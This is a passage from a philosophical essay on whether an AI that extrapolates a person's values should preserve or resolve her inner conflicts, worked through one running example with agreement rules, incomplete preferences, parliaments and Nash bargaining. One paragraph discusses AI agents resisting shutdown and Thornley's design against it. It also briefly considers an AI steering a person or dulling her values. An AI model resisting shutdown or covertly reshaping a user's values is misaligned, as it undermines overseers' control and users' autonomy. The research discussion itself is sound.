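D. Justin Coates defends ambivalence more generally in *In Praise of Ambivalence* (2023). He argues against the philosophers he calls Unificationists, from Plato and Augustine to Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard. They hold that ambivalent people can't settle their wills in the way autonomy requires. In their view, such people also lack a source of meaning because they can't fully affirm their lives and choices, and lack integrity because they act in self-defeating ways.

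Coates replies that good agency regularly requires ambivalence. If two things are both worth wanting, someone who appreciates them properly will feel drawn to both. If Ana left without a pang, she might be admirably decisive, or she might have stopped noticing what her parents were losing.

In practice, the most serious objection is that inner conflict is self-defeating. Ana might take the post, fly home every weekend, do the research badly, and lose the post within a year. But she would have failed because of indecision, since she could care just as much about both and still make a plan and keep to it.

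If Coates is right, the clause *knew more* may sometimes work against *cohere rather than interfere*, because knowledge can intensify a conflict as well as resolve it.

Preserving a conflict is easiest to defend when only circumstances prevent a person from having two good things together. Williams set aside conflicts in which no possible world would satisfy both sides, such as a man's belief that he ought both to avoid all blood sports and to hunt foxes. He doubted that they raised interesting questions of their own. Marino (2011) addresses these conflicts in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*. She considers only attitudes that a person endorses, not passing cravings, and argues that valuing things that could not exist together is not in itself irrational or self-undermining.

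Ana's divided attitude to her own ambition comes close to this, because a job near her parents would end the conflict between Care and Work but leave her still divided about her ambition.

It's hard to see why this second conflict should make her irrational if the first doesn't. In both she has to choose and loses something she values. The difference is that no change in circumstances could spare her the second loss. Even if valuing something means judging it good, she isn't inconsistently judging the same thing both good and not good. She can think that ambition is good because it gets the research done and bad because it makes her neglect people. Williams treats Agamemnon the same way, tracing "he ought to kill her and ought not to" back to his separate duties as a commander and a father.

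Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* defines ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire and argues that it is sometimes appropriate. A father seeing his daughter off to university may want her to go and also want her to stay. It would be odd to tell him that one of these desires must be a mistake. An AI that extrapolated his values until only one desire remained would miss something true about his situation.

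### Integrity without unity

Cheshire Calhoun's "Standing for Something" (1995) disputes the idea that integrity requires inner unity. Weithman (1995), reviewing the paper, lists three views of integrity that Calhoun rejects: having an integrated self, keeping the commitments that make up one's identity, and keeping one's hands clean. For Calhoun, people have integrity when they stand by their own best judgment in front of others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both her account and the integrated-self view among the most important accounts of integrity.

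Calhoun discusses the philosopher María Lugones, who was Latina and a lesbian. Lugones found that her Latino community condemned her sexuality and that her lesbian community had little room for her culture. She could have become more unified by giving up one of these ways of life. But if her best judgment was that both had a claim on her, giving one up to end the tension would have shown less integrity. An accurate account of what she stood for has to include the conflict.

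Cottingham, in *Integrity and Fragmentation*, makes a reasonable case for the opposing view. He argues that a good life has to be integrated, because unresolved conflicts may derail a person's plans. Drawing on psychoanalysis, he thinks integration takes a long and difficult process of self-discovery. So he needn't disagree with Velleman about the Rat Man, who achieved the appearance of unity by avoiding self-discovery. The danger Cottingham describes also doesn't fit Lugones very well, because she knew about her conflict and wrote about it openly. A conflict is more likely to wreck someone's plans unexpectedly if they hide it from themselves.

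### What exactly should an AI preserve?

"Preserving" Ana's conflict could mean keeping both values in the AI's output, keeping the tension she feels, or keeping her able to struggle with it. An AI could do any one of these without the others.

The AI would keep both values in the output by listing Care and Work among the things Ana wants, even if it then recommended the post abroad. Williams's argument supports this, and it requires little extra work. It's also compatible with resolving the conflict through a utility function, as long as the AI keeps the Care and Work columns as well as the total. Staying and going can have the same total even though staying leaves Work at 0 and going leaves Care at 0, and the AI needs to know which value was left at 0 to help her afterwards.

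Keeping the felt tension is harder to defend. Suppose the AI learns of a similar job twenty minutes from Ana's parents' house. It would be perverse to hide the news so that she could stay torn, because her distress isn't valuable in itself. Coates's argument doesn't imply otherwise. He defends her response to two things that matter, and when she can have both, she has less to be distressed about.

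There is still something wrong with ending the tension by changing Ana instead of her situation. An AI might steer her towards friends who never mention their parents, until she no longer felt guilty. She would feel better, but her parents would be just as lonely. Similarly, if the AI extrapolates to a contented Ana by dulling her response to one side of the conflict, her contentment is no evidence about what the actual Ana wants.

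An AI that preserved Ana's ability to keep struggling would make sure she could reopen the question later. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* supports something like this. It criticizes the ideal of wholeheartedness for treating ambivalence and conflict as defects, and instead proposes an ideal of humility, on which the self is multiple and precarious. On that view, Ana shouldn't expect any settlement to be final.

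Being unable to change course would hurt her more if the AI had sent her home for good than if it had split her time permanently. Let *k* again be the number of points of Work that a point of Care is worth to her. Suppose the AI takes *k* to be 1 and arranges for her to split her time permanently, which scores 13. If *k* later rises to 2, splitting scores 19 and staying with her parents would score 20. If *k* falls to 0.4, splitting scores 9.4 and the post would score 10. In both cases, she loses at most 1 point by being unable to change. If the AI had instead sent her home for good and *k* fell to 0.4, staying would score only 4, which is 6 points less than the post.

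So on these figures, the power to reconsider is worth a lot after a one-sided choice but little after a compromise. The figures leave out any value Ana places on running her own life. They also leave out what she could lose by keeping her options open. That loss could be large, because her parents won't live forever and the institute abroad may not hold the post.

### Does conflict hurt?

A simpler objection to preserving the conflict is that being torn is miserable. For decades, psychologists have studied whether it is, mostly by looking at goal conflict, where pursuing one goal makes another harder to reach. They distinguish this from ambivalence, their term for conflicting feelings about a single goal.

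*Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), by Robert Emmons and Laura King, reports two studies with 88 undergraduates. Each student listed 15 things they were trying to do in life, and rated how much these conflicted and how ambivalent they felt about each one. The researchers tracked the students' moods and physical symptoms with diaries and repeated reports during the day. Students with more conflict and ambivalence tended to have more negative moods and more physical complaints.

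Later reviews mostly agree that inner conflict is linked to lower well-being, but agree less on how strongly. *Goal conflict and well-being* (Kelly, Mansell and Wood, 2015) found weaker evidence of harm for goal conflict than for ambivalence or self-discrepancy, which is the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be. A meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal (2017) pooled the existing studies and found that people with more goal conflict tend to have more psychological distress and lower well-being. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) reviewed thirty years of research and found its methods and terms surprisingly varied. That makes any pooled figure hard to interpret, because the studies behind it may not have measured the same thing.

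*The Role of Inter-goal Conflict in Depressive Symptomatology* (Iszard, 2021) looked only at depression in adults and found ten eligible studies. The results were mixed, with small to medium effects. Most of the studies measured goal conflict and depression at a single point in time, and the few that followed people over time did not support the idea that goal conflict causes depression.

The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey of more than 200 young adults in which goal conflict and ambivalence were each linked to symptoms of anxiety and depression. This doesn't establish that conflict causes distress. Neither conflict nor ambivalence predicted that the symptoms would get worse over the following month, though a month is too short to rule out slower harm. The link could also run the other way, since a depressed person may see two goals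 as incompatible when someone else would think both could fit into a busy week. Or a shortage of money or time could cause both the conflict and the distress.

Some later results are weaker still. *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 846 Chinese college students. The correlation between goal conflict and life satisfaction was only −0.07, so conflict accounted for about half a percent of the variation in satisfaction. Students with more conflict did report more mixed emotions (a correlation of 0.38), and those with more mixed emotions were somewhat less satisfied (−0.18). Once the researchers took mixed emotions into account, almost no link between conflict and satisfaction remained. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* (2023) found no significant effect of goal conflict on life satisfaction.

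If Sun and colleagues are right about the mechanism, feeling torn harms people, and having competing goals does little harm by itself. An AI could then keep both of Ana's values in its output with almost no harm to her, and most of the harm would come from preserving the felt tension. But the students filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting of about ten minutes, so we can't tell from the data what caused what. The questions were also about conflict over the last few days, which may have little to do with a conflict that shapes a whole life.

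How people handle a conflict may matter as much as how strong it is. *Individual differences in mixed emotions moderate the negative consequences of goal conflict* uses more than 2,500 reports collected from 73 people as they went about their lives. The link between goal conflict and a lower sense of purpose depended on how prone people were to mixed emotions.

*The Take Control Course*, a 2016 clinical paper, describes a woman with anxiety who wanted to let her daughter do normal things and also wanted to keep her safe. The paper treats lasting conflict as a cause of distress, but adds that many parents manage this same conflict with some balance and flexibility. The woman needs a better way of living with both wishes, because her daughter would be worse off if an AI ended the conflict by deleting either one.

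These studies compare people who have more conflict with people who have less. None tests what happens when someone loses a value they endorse, as Ana would if one side of her conflict were removed. Even clear proof that conflict hurts wouldn't show that extrapolation should resolve it. Grief hurts too, but most mourners would refuse a drug that ended it by making them stop caring about the person who died.

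### Conflicts people want to be rid of

Many people with an addiction would gladly take such a drug. A smoker who wants to quit may be divided for decades, and few people think an AI should preserve his craving out of respect for who he is. If it's right to remove his conflict, defenders of preservation need a way to distinguish it from Ana's.

Whether the person wants to be rid of one side is not a reliable test of whether to resolve the conflict. It gives the right answer for the smoker and for Fred, but the wrong one for Huck, who wishes he were man enough to turn Jim in, and probably for the Rat Man. *Backsliding and Bad Faith* points out that someone who disowns part of themselves may be aspiring to change or may be in denial, and they can use the same words in either case.

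Velleman's story of a colleague who quit smoking suggests a better test. The colleague, who studied rational choice, found that skipping the next cigarette never seemed worth it, because he could always quit after that one. He managed to quit by not thinking of himself as a smoker. Velleman suggests that he pretended to have no craving and got so carried away that the pretence came true. He had been deeply conflicted as a smoker, but when he lost the habit he also lost his reasons for smoking, which left his reasons against it unopposed.

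If a drug removed Ana's wish to look after her parents, however, they would still be old and lonely, and they would still be her parents. In Kahn's terms, the smoker's cure cancels his reason to smoke, while Ana's drug would only stop her from responding to a reason she still had. So the AI could ask each of them whether losing the desire would mean losing anything important. The smoker might mention a small pleasure, while Ana would say that her parents would lose a daughter who cared about them.

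The AI should put this question to a well-informed person who still has both desires. If it asked a version of Ana who had already taken the drug, she might not see why the question mattered. This approach also gives a better result in Huck's case. Once he understood what slavery does to Jim, he would see that Jim would lose his only protector if Huck lost his sympathy for him. Fred can give up his hatred, but if Steve really does hurt people, Fred has reason to keep his concern for the victims. After learning more about himself, the Rat Man might find that some of his anger was about something his father had actually done.

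There is some indirect evidence that it matters whether a goal is one's own. *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, a meta-analysis by Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), found that people who pursue goals of their own tend to have higher well-being than people who pursue goals they feel pushed into. Both of Ana's aims are her own in this sense, unlike a craving that someone disowns. But the finding concerns why people pursue their goals, so it can't show that keeping two conflicting goals would be good for her.

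The test is least reliable when a desire affects the judgment that the AI consults. Someone with anorexia may regard the illness as part of who she is, and say sincerely that she would lose something precious without it. More information about the medical risks might not change her mind. A drinker may be even harder to classify, because he wants to lose the craving but would miss the evenings with friends that came with it. The AI can at least separate the craving from the company, by looking for ways he could spend time with people without drinking.

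Ana's answers about her ambition would also vary with her mood, and the AI has reason to leave the ambition in place while those answers conflict. If keeping it turns out to be a mistake, she can still ask the AI to remove it, but if the AI removes it by mistake, she may not want it back.

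## Acting only on what the parts agree on

An AI that leaves Ana's ambition alone while her answers about it conflict follows a broader rule of acting only where the sides of a person agree and leaving everything else open. Yudkowsky gave the same rule in 2008 when he said, as quoted on LessWrong, that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of a person's volition.

The agreement rule is attractive because nobody has to decide how to weigh Care against Work, or which part of Ana is the real one. But Ana still has a decision to make, and an AI that does nothing can affect how it turns out, so the rule isn't necessarily safe even if inaction is its worst result.

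### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from the 2004 formula's clauses on convergence and coherence. Yudkowsky would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try the steps in another order before concluding that people want nothing coherent, but it shouldn't search through every possible method for one that yields agreement. With enough methods to choose from, an AI could probably find one that makes anyone appear to have no inner conflicts.

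According to Arbital, if people agree that they don't want a runaway AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, a friendly AI should protect them and leave the toppings alone. If it finds no agreement at all, its designers have probably chosen a poor definition of what people want. Ana wants her parents to be safe whichever life she leads, so the AI can work on that immediately and leave open only where she lives.

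Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be slower to act on a yes than on a no, especially when the extrapolation is doubtful. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it's probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

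Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the core of CEV and into what he calls a "Nice Place to Live", one kind of world that people might choose once the AI had worked out what they wanted. He worried that a built-in requirement to compromise is very hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. Similarly, if Ana lives near her parents and every change needs the consent of both parts, Care can block any new way of settling the matter that might send her abroad.

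The ban on forcing an answer stayed in the core. But the core does not itself require an AI to be cautious about contested choices. The AI would be cautious only if extrapolated humanity wanted it to be. The 2008 remark applies something like the old rule to a single person, but leaves out the earlier detail about how much agreement is enough.

### What changes inside one person

Yudkowsky expects an AI to predict some wishes of billions of people much more reliably than the wishes of one person, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down but not which ones. Ana has only two parts, so if the AI misreads one, there are too few others to average out the error.

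People who disagree can also live differently. If you like onions on your pizza and your neighbour likes mushrooms, an AI that leaves the matter open lets you both have what you want. But Ana's parts share one body and one working week, so leaving the matter open can't give both Care a life near her parents and Work a life abroad.

Yudkowsky's rules also give less weight to muddled opposition. Within one person, this favors whichever part has fewer doubts. Suppose Ana is proud of her devotion to her parents but half ashamed of her ambition. Objections from the part of her that cares about work would then count for less, even if her shame only reflects what her family taught her about daughters with careers.

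The agreement rule also needs a separate way to decide which of a person's desires count. When applying the rule to humanity, Yudkowsky counts every living person, but nobody has a list of a person's parts. If a smoker's craving counts as a part, his parts don't agree on quitting, and the AI does nothing about his smoking. One participant in *CEV*, an online discussion of coherence and extrapolation, was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

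### Three options and a deadline

Ana's parts agree only that splitting her time (worth 6 to Care and 7 to Work) is better than doing neither (worth 1 to each). So the agreement rule excludes doing neither. It can't rank the other three options, because switching between any two of them helps one part and hurts the other.

Decision theorists call preferences incomplete when someone neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and in law. You can often recognize incompleteness by improving one option slightly. If Ana were indifferent between staying and going, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't, which suggests that her preferences are incomplete.

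An AI could miss the gap if it only asked Ana to pick. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone with two competing utility functions who has to choose between options she can't compare. In the model, she combines the two functions using a mental weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Let *w* be the weight Ana gives Care on a particular day, with 1 − *w* for Work. She picks staying over splitting when *w* is above about 0.64, and going over splitting when it is below about 0.33. Her answers may change from day to day, but she will never pick doing neither over splitting.

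Benavoli and colleagues show that if an AI assumes a person with inner conflicts has only one utility function, it will treat her as someone who makes mistakes about what she wants. If it also has no doubts about its estimate of her utility, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues want to let people answer that they can't compare two options. The AI can then rank one option above another only when it is better by all of the person's utility functions. Otherwise the AI stays undecided and does nothing.

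Doing nothing still has a result. Suppose the institute wants an answer within a month. If the AI waits and Ana is still torn by then, the offer lapses and she stays. Care gets 10 and Work gets 0, as if the AI had sided with Care. Benavoli and colleagues build a similar default into their model, in which the person keeps the status quo unless the alternative is better. For Ana, that default decides the outcome, and it favours Care only because she was living near her parents when the offer came. If she had already been working abroad when they began to need her, doing nothing would have kept her there.

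The AI could instead keep her options open more actively, by persuading the institute to wait. The cheesecake example supports this, since the AI would be preventing a loss without steering her. But her two parts don't agree even on an extension. If the post lapses, Care gets 10 for certain, whereas an extension might leave it with 6 or 0. The AI would need a separate reason to ask for more time, such as a wish of Ana's to make the decision herself rather than have it settled by a deadline. She very likely has that wish, but acting on it would give her a few more months at most, and her parents are getting older.

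The result of a veto also depends on the baseline. Suppose each part can block anything that is worse for it than doing neither. Work blocks staying, which it scores at 0 compared with 1 for doing neither. Care blocks going for the same reason, so splitting is the only improvement left. If the baseline is instead Ana's present life near her parents, Care blocks every option except staying, and nothing changes. Somebody has to choose the baseline, as in many kinds of bargaining.

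Acting on agreement can also conflict with holding options open. Suppose the AI predicts that Ana, left alone, will end up either staying or going, with probability *p* of staying. Care would then get 10*p* on average, and Work 10(1 − *p*). Splitting gives Care 6 and Work 7, so both do better by splitting whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6. In that range, the agreement rule favours steering her towards the split, while the instruction to hold options open favours waiting.

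Arbital suggests something like flipping a coin when two people want different juices and no available juice suits both. For Ana, a fair coin would give each part an average of 5, which is worse for both than splitting. Flipping a coin would be reasonable only if the institute refused to let her work part-time.

Yudkowsky's reluctance to steer people favours waiting. So does any value Ana places on making her own choice, which the scores leave out. But he also suggests that an AI might pick something good enough across the range of volitions a population might turn out to have. If 6 out of 10 is good enough, an AI following that approach would choose splitting for Ana. He doesn't specify a threshold, and if each part needed at least 7, no option would pass.

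### Choosing again and again

An AI that serves Ana for years will face many choices on which her parts disagree, and its decisions could gradually favour one side. In *why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it were maximizing a single utility function. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off, by its own standards, than another it could have followed. If they are right, the AI can't keep the preferences of Care and Work separate without sometimes missing opportunities that both parts would have welcomed.

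A commenter replies that this argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent refuses any trade that looks worse by even one of its standards. This gives each standard a veto over every step, which can be wasteful. Suppose a year at the institute would qualify Ana for a research job in her parents' town, worth 10 for Care and 6 for Work. Care vetoes the year away, so she never gets the job, even though it would leave Care no worse off in the long run and Work much better off.

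The AI can avoid this by comparing whole plans. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent can do so without making its preferences complete. Roughly, the agent avoids any currently acceptable plan that is worse than one it could have followed earlier. Suppose Ana turns down the post, and the institute then offers it again with a smaller research budget. Neither staying nor taking the smaller post is better for both parts. But accepting now would leave her with a worse version of the post she turned down, so Petersen's rule excludes it.

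The AI then acts as if Ana preferred staying to the smaller post, although she has no such preference. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that, after enough choices, an agent might behave as though it had ranked everything. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this isn't a real change when the agent knows from the start which options may come up. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict what it will reach, but it could have chosen either at the start.

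Unexpected options can close some of the gaps in an agent's rankings, but Petersen proves a limit to this. When the agent can rank options within each class but not across classes, at least one option from each class stays unranked against the others, however many choices the agent makes. The proof assumes that the agent's rankings are consistent and that no chance events intervene. If all the lives near Ana's parents formed one class and all the lives abroad another, the AI would never have to treat the best life at home as better than the best life abroad, or the reverse.

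Wentworth objects in the comments that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks one of several acceptable plans. From then on, it acts as if it had preferred that plan all along. Petersen answers that the agent still has no preference between the plans and might choose differently if it faced the choice again. This is a good answer about the agent's preferences, but it is less reassuring for Ana, who will live only one of these lives. If the AI picks the plan arbitrarily, it settles her conflict by chance, so it also needs a way to let her choose.

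Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes a design that comes closer to this, though he developed it to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. He would train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather do good work than bad before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight, and it ignores how likely each is.

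An AI for Ana could have preferences structured the same way. It would prefer a better life near her parents to a worse one there, and a better life abroad to a worse one there, without preferring either place. It would look for a good carer in case she stays and a good flat in case she goes, but it would not try to make either outcome more likely.

But ignoring the odds is wasteful. Even if Ana is 95% likely to stay, the AI may put a lot of work into the flat. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make AI models perform considerably worse, and doubts that the case for accepting this loss is strong enough yet.

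An AI that ignores the odds of Ana leaving also does nothing to keep them from changing. The carer might be so good that Ana no longer feels needed at home, which would make her much more likely to leave. The AI wouldn't have hired the carer for that reason, but its preferences would give it no reason to avoid this effect.

### Does the rule erase inner plurality?

Under the agreement rule, Ana keeps both sides of herself, but the AI doesn't promote the aims on which they conflict. It could also accidentally help to erase one side.

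An AI could erase one side of a woman's inner conflict by editing her until she stopped caring about it. To find out what she wants, CEV extrapolates a model of her and leaves the woman herself unchanged. The agreement rule also gives her some protection afterwards. Her wish for less ambition conflicts with her wish for less guilt, so the AI grants neither.

The version for all humanity protects inner conflicts less securely. Yudkowsky accepts as a real possibility that 80% of people might share a selfish volition and use the AI to make the other 20% grow up selfish too. In principle, a majority that disapproved of people with inner conflicts could likewise have the AI resolve those conflicts.

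Omission, by contrast, is part of the design. Ana keeps both of her values, but the AI pursues neither where they conflict, so she has to pursue them herself. The AI does help with the things she is undivided about. A modestly powerful AI would hardly change the balance of her life this way, but a superintelligence might make her healthy, safe and comfortable while doing little for the two things she cares about most.

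A part might also fade because the person no longer has occasion to act on it. Nearly everyone wants old people to have good care and science to cure diseases, so suppose the AI provides both. Ana's parents no longer need her to look after them, or the AI finishes her research programme in an afternoon. Ten years later, she may no longer feel the pull of the side she stopped acting on, even though nobody overruled Care or Work and she may have welcomed every step.

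A defender of CEV can reply that the AI is supposed to look ahead for regret. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now", and his proposal makes it easier to stop a change than to bring one about. If Ana would one day regret losing her caring side, that should count against a world that neglects it.

Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want the AI to provide emergency help and a few background rules, rather than arrange their lives in detail. He thinks seeing the AI's reasoning might hurt people, because they should work out their own philosophies. If Ana learned that her extrapolation mostly favoured science, for example, she might stop thinking about the question. Ordinary life also deprives parts of people of what sustains them, as when parents die or institutes close.

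That last point is true, but a loss that an AI can foresee is harder to excuse than one caused by bad luck. Predicting Ana's regret is also least useful when she most needs it, because she may feel no regret at all if a part of her has withered completely. The AI would have to ask her beforehand, as it would with a drug that took away her wish to look after her parents. The few background rules are part of the material that Yudkowsky moved out of the core, so they protect Ana only if humanity turns out to want them.

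As a more direct safeguard, the AI could count the loss of such occasions as a downside. Before taking over the care of Ana's parents, it could ask her which parts she wants to keep. She might hand over the night shifts and go on cooking Sunday lunch.

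## Giving each part a vote or a bargaining share

The agreement rule leaves Ana to make her biggest decision herself, or to have it settled by default when the institute's deadline passes. An AI could instead use a procedure that gives Care and Work a fair say, and act on the result even where they disagree. The AI would discard neither part, and nobody would have to say which one is the real Ana. But somebody has to design the procedure, and procedures that all look fair can lead to different decisions.

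### A parliament of possible Anas

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (who posts as crazy88) described one such procedure in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. They borrowed the idea of an inner parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths of development. It then appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on her options and trade with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson were answering David Sobel's complaint that idealized selves give conflicting advice. Yudkowsky, commenting on their post, called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for that problem.

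A parliament suits extrapolation with multiple endpoints. If some runs end with Ana as a devoted daughter and others with her as a devoted scientist, the delegates disagree and can bargain. But if extrapolation ends with Ana still torn, every delegate has the same inner conflict, so they have no disagreement to bargain over and can't reach a decision. The AI would have to give the seats to Care and Work instead.

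Muehlhauser and Williamson left the voting rules open. Newberry and Ord propose some in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, and every option has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A majority can't ignore a minority, because even a few votes for an awful option give it a real chance of winning, so all the delegates have a reason to look for a compromise.

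Suppose half the delegates are daughters who score Ana's options as Care does, and half are scientists who score them as Work does. If they all vote for their favourites, each side expects 5. Splitting her time would give the daughters 6 and the scientists 7, so they all vote for that instead. With 70 daughters and 30 scientists, the daughters expect 7 without a deal and would get only 6 from splitting, so they won't agree to all vote for it. They might still give it some of their votes if the scientists stopped voting for the post. Both groups do better than they would without a deal if splitting gets between about 43% and 75% of the votes and staying gets the rest.

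Newberry and Ord don't want a real lottery, since it might select an option that hardly any delegate supports. Instead, the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. The delegates are imaginary, so the designer can stipulate that they never find out. But this weakens the protection for minorities. If the daughters and scientists agree to give splitting 45% of the votes, the scientists think it has a 45% chance of being chosen, when in fact Ana is certain to stay at home.

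Voting can also produce circular preferences, which Newberry and Ord count as a major theoretical defect. Suppose a third of the delegates rank staying first, splitting second and going last, another third rank splitting first, going second and staying last, and the remaining third rank going first, staying second and splitting last. Then two thirds prefer staying to splitting, two thirds prefer splitting to going, and two thirds prefer going to staying. Each delegate is consistent, but as a group their preferences are circular, like those of the person with circular tastes in pizza, and extrapolation was supposed to fix that problem.

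The outcome also depends on which delegates are admitted. Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random would give insane delegates most of the votes. A commenter on their post worried that delegates might serve their own interests, for example by arguing for whichever life would make the person most like them. A designer can screen out insane and selfish delegates, but one who thinks ambition is unhealthy could use the same screening to exclude the scientists.

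### Adding the scores or multiplying them

If Care and Work are the parts represented, the AI can calculate a compromise from their scores without having them debate. The simplest way is to add the scores, which *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes as the most commonly accepted method for people who value different things. The paper compares this with a contractualist method, which looks for something the parties could agree to.

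If the AI fixes a weight for Care and gives Work the rest, the cut-offs are the same ones that governed Ana's changing choices from day to day. She stays home when Care's weight is above 7/11, goes when it is below 1/3, and splits her time in between. But a small change in the weight can change the answer abruptly. At 0.63 she splits her time, while at 0.64 she stays home for good and Work's score drops from 7 to 0.

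Newberry and Ord think that adding up each side's weighted scores typically favors one side's preferred option over a compromise. A compromise that is only moderately good for each side may not have the highest total under any weights, and even a fairly good one wins only for a narrow range of weights.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution to bargaining problems in 1950. It starts from a fallback, which is what each side would get if they failed to agree. The AI multiplies the two sides' gains over their fallbacks for each option, then picks the option with the highest product. If the fallback is 0 for both, splitting scores 6 × 7 = 42, doing neither scores 1, and staying and going each score 0 because they leave one side with nothing.

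Doubling all of Work's scores would double every product and leave the order unchanged, so the AI no longer needs *k*, the exchange rate between Care and Work, which it couldn't get from Ana's table. The three inferior research posts that disrupted Armstrong's rescaling also don't affect the result when the scores are multiplied, because each scores 0 for Care and 9 for Work, giving a product of 0.

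Now suppose the travelling exhausts Ana, so splitting her time is worth only 4 to each side. With equal weights, adding the scores gives splitting a total of 8, so it loses to either extreme, which totals 10. If the AI has to pick one option outright, multiplying the scores still favours splitting, by 16 to 0. But if the AI can choose at random, a fair coin toss between staying and going gives each side 5 on average. Multiplying those averages gives 25, so this method now favours the coin toss over splitting.

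In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's method to moral uncertainty, with the rival theories as the bargainers. It bothers them that the method values a gamble exactly as highly as a sure compromise with the same average scores. They imagine a donor, James, who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these people would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. James could at least toss again next year and expect the results to even out eventually, but Ana's parents won't live long enough for many tosses.

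Choosing the coin flip also breaks a rule that anyone with a single utility function must follow. If two options are equally good, a gamble between them can't be better than either. Staying and going both have a product of 0, but the gamble between them has 25. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agents, accepts this result and rejects the rule. His *geometric rationality* combines the wishes of several people, or several parts of one person, by multiplying their utilities instead of adding them, with each side's weight as an exponent. He thinks rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness by agreement, as Care and Work do with the coin. *unpacking geometric rationality* calls such gambles crucial to the approach's benefits and notes that the calculation assumes a fallback of zero.

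A fair coin toss may not settle the conflict, though. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on theories of agency, points out that whoever loses has a strong incentive to back out of the deal. If Ana moves abroad because of the toss, she'll miss her parents as much as she would have without it, and she may well want to toss again.

### Setting the terms

In a wage dispute, what happens if the talks fail is a matter of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no such fact when the talks are only a metaphor, so the designer has to choose a fallback. They consider giving each side its worst available outcome, holding a lottery in which each side's favourite option has a chance equal to that side's weight, or using an external fallback such as doing nothing.

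Using each side's worst outcome as its fallback is less neutral than it sounds, because the fallback can then depend on options Ana would never choose. If she could also break off all contact with her parents, and this scored −50 for Care and 0 for Work, Care's fallback would drop to −50.

| Option | Sum of scores | Product, fallback 0 and 0 | Product, fallback −50 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near her parents | 10 | 0 | 0 |
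| Take the post abroad | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Split her time | 13 | 42 | 392 |
| Do neither | 2 | 1 | 51 |

The method now selects going abroad. Even with the daughter abroad, Care gains a lot compared with losing touch altogether, so the method gives less weight to any further gain for Care. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to calculate the fallback without any option that is worse than another for one side and no better for the other. This excludes breaking off contact and returns the fallback to 0.

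Alternatively, the AI could base the fallback on its prediction of what Ana would do if left alone. If she has a 70% chance of staying and a 30% chance of going, the fallback is worth 7 to Care and 3 to Work, as in the parliament with 70 daughters. Splitting her time is now worse for Care than the fallback, and the highest product comes from a gamble with a 59% chance of splitting and a 41% chance of staying. This choice of fallback respects Ana's leanings, but if she leans towards home only because her family has been making her feel guilty, it rewards them for doing so.

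The result also depends on how the parts are listed. A designer might list Ana's love for her mother and her love for her father as separate parts and give all three parts equal weight. Care then has two thirds of the total weight, which is more than 7/11, so adding the scores favors going home. Multiplying the scores is less sensitive to this change, and gives Ana a 5 in 6 chance of splitting her time and a 1 in 6 chance of staying.

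Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that under Nash's method, splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the outcome if the copies share its original weight. This prevents double counting, but someone must first decide Care's original weight.

Sometimes there is a good reason to divide a part. Garrabrant imagines someone with two thirds of their weight on saving the world and one third on playing video games, who doesn't know which of five levels of influence they will have. If the wish to play is a single part, bargaining puts all the gaming into the two cases with the least influence. But someone who ends up with a lot of influence gets nothing out of games they would have played in another case. Garrabrant therefore divides the wish into five parts, one for each case, and the person then spends a fifth of their time on games even in the case where they have the most influence.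 Similarly, if Ana wants to be at her mother's birthday, ten extra visits in August may not make up for missing it.

Weights are easier to find in moral uncertainty than in Ana's case. Someone who is 70% confident in a theory has a natural reason to give it 70% of the seats. Ana cares about both her parents and her research, and neither concern is a guess that might turn out false, so she has no degree of confidence in Care that could set its share of the seats.

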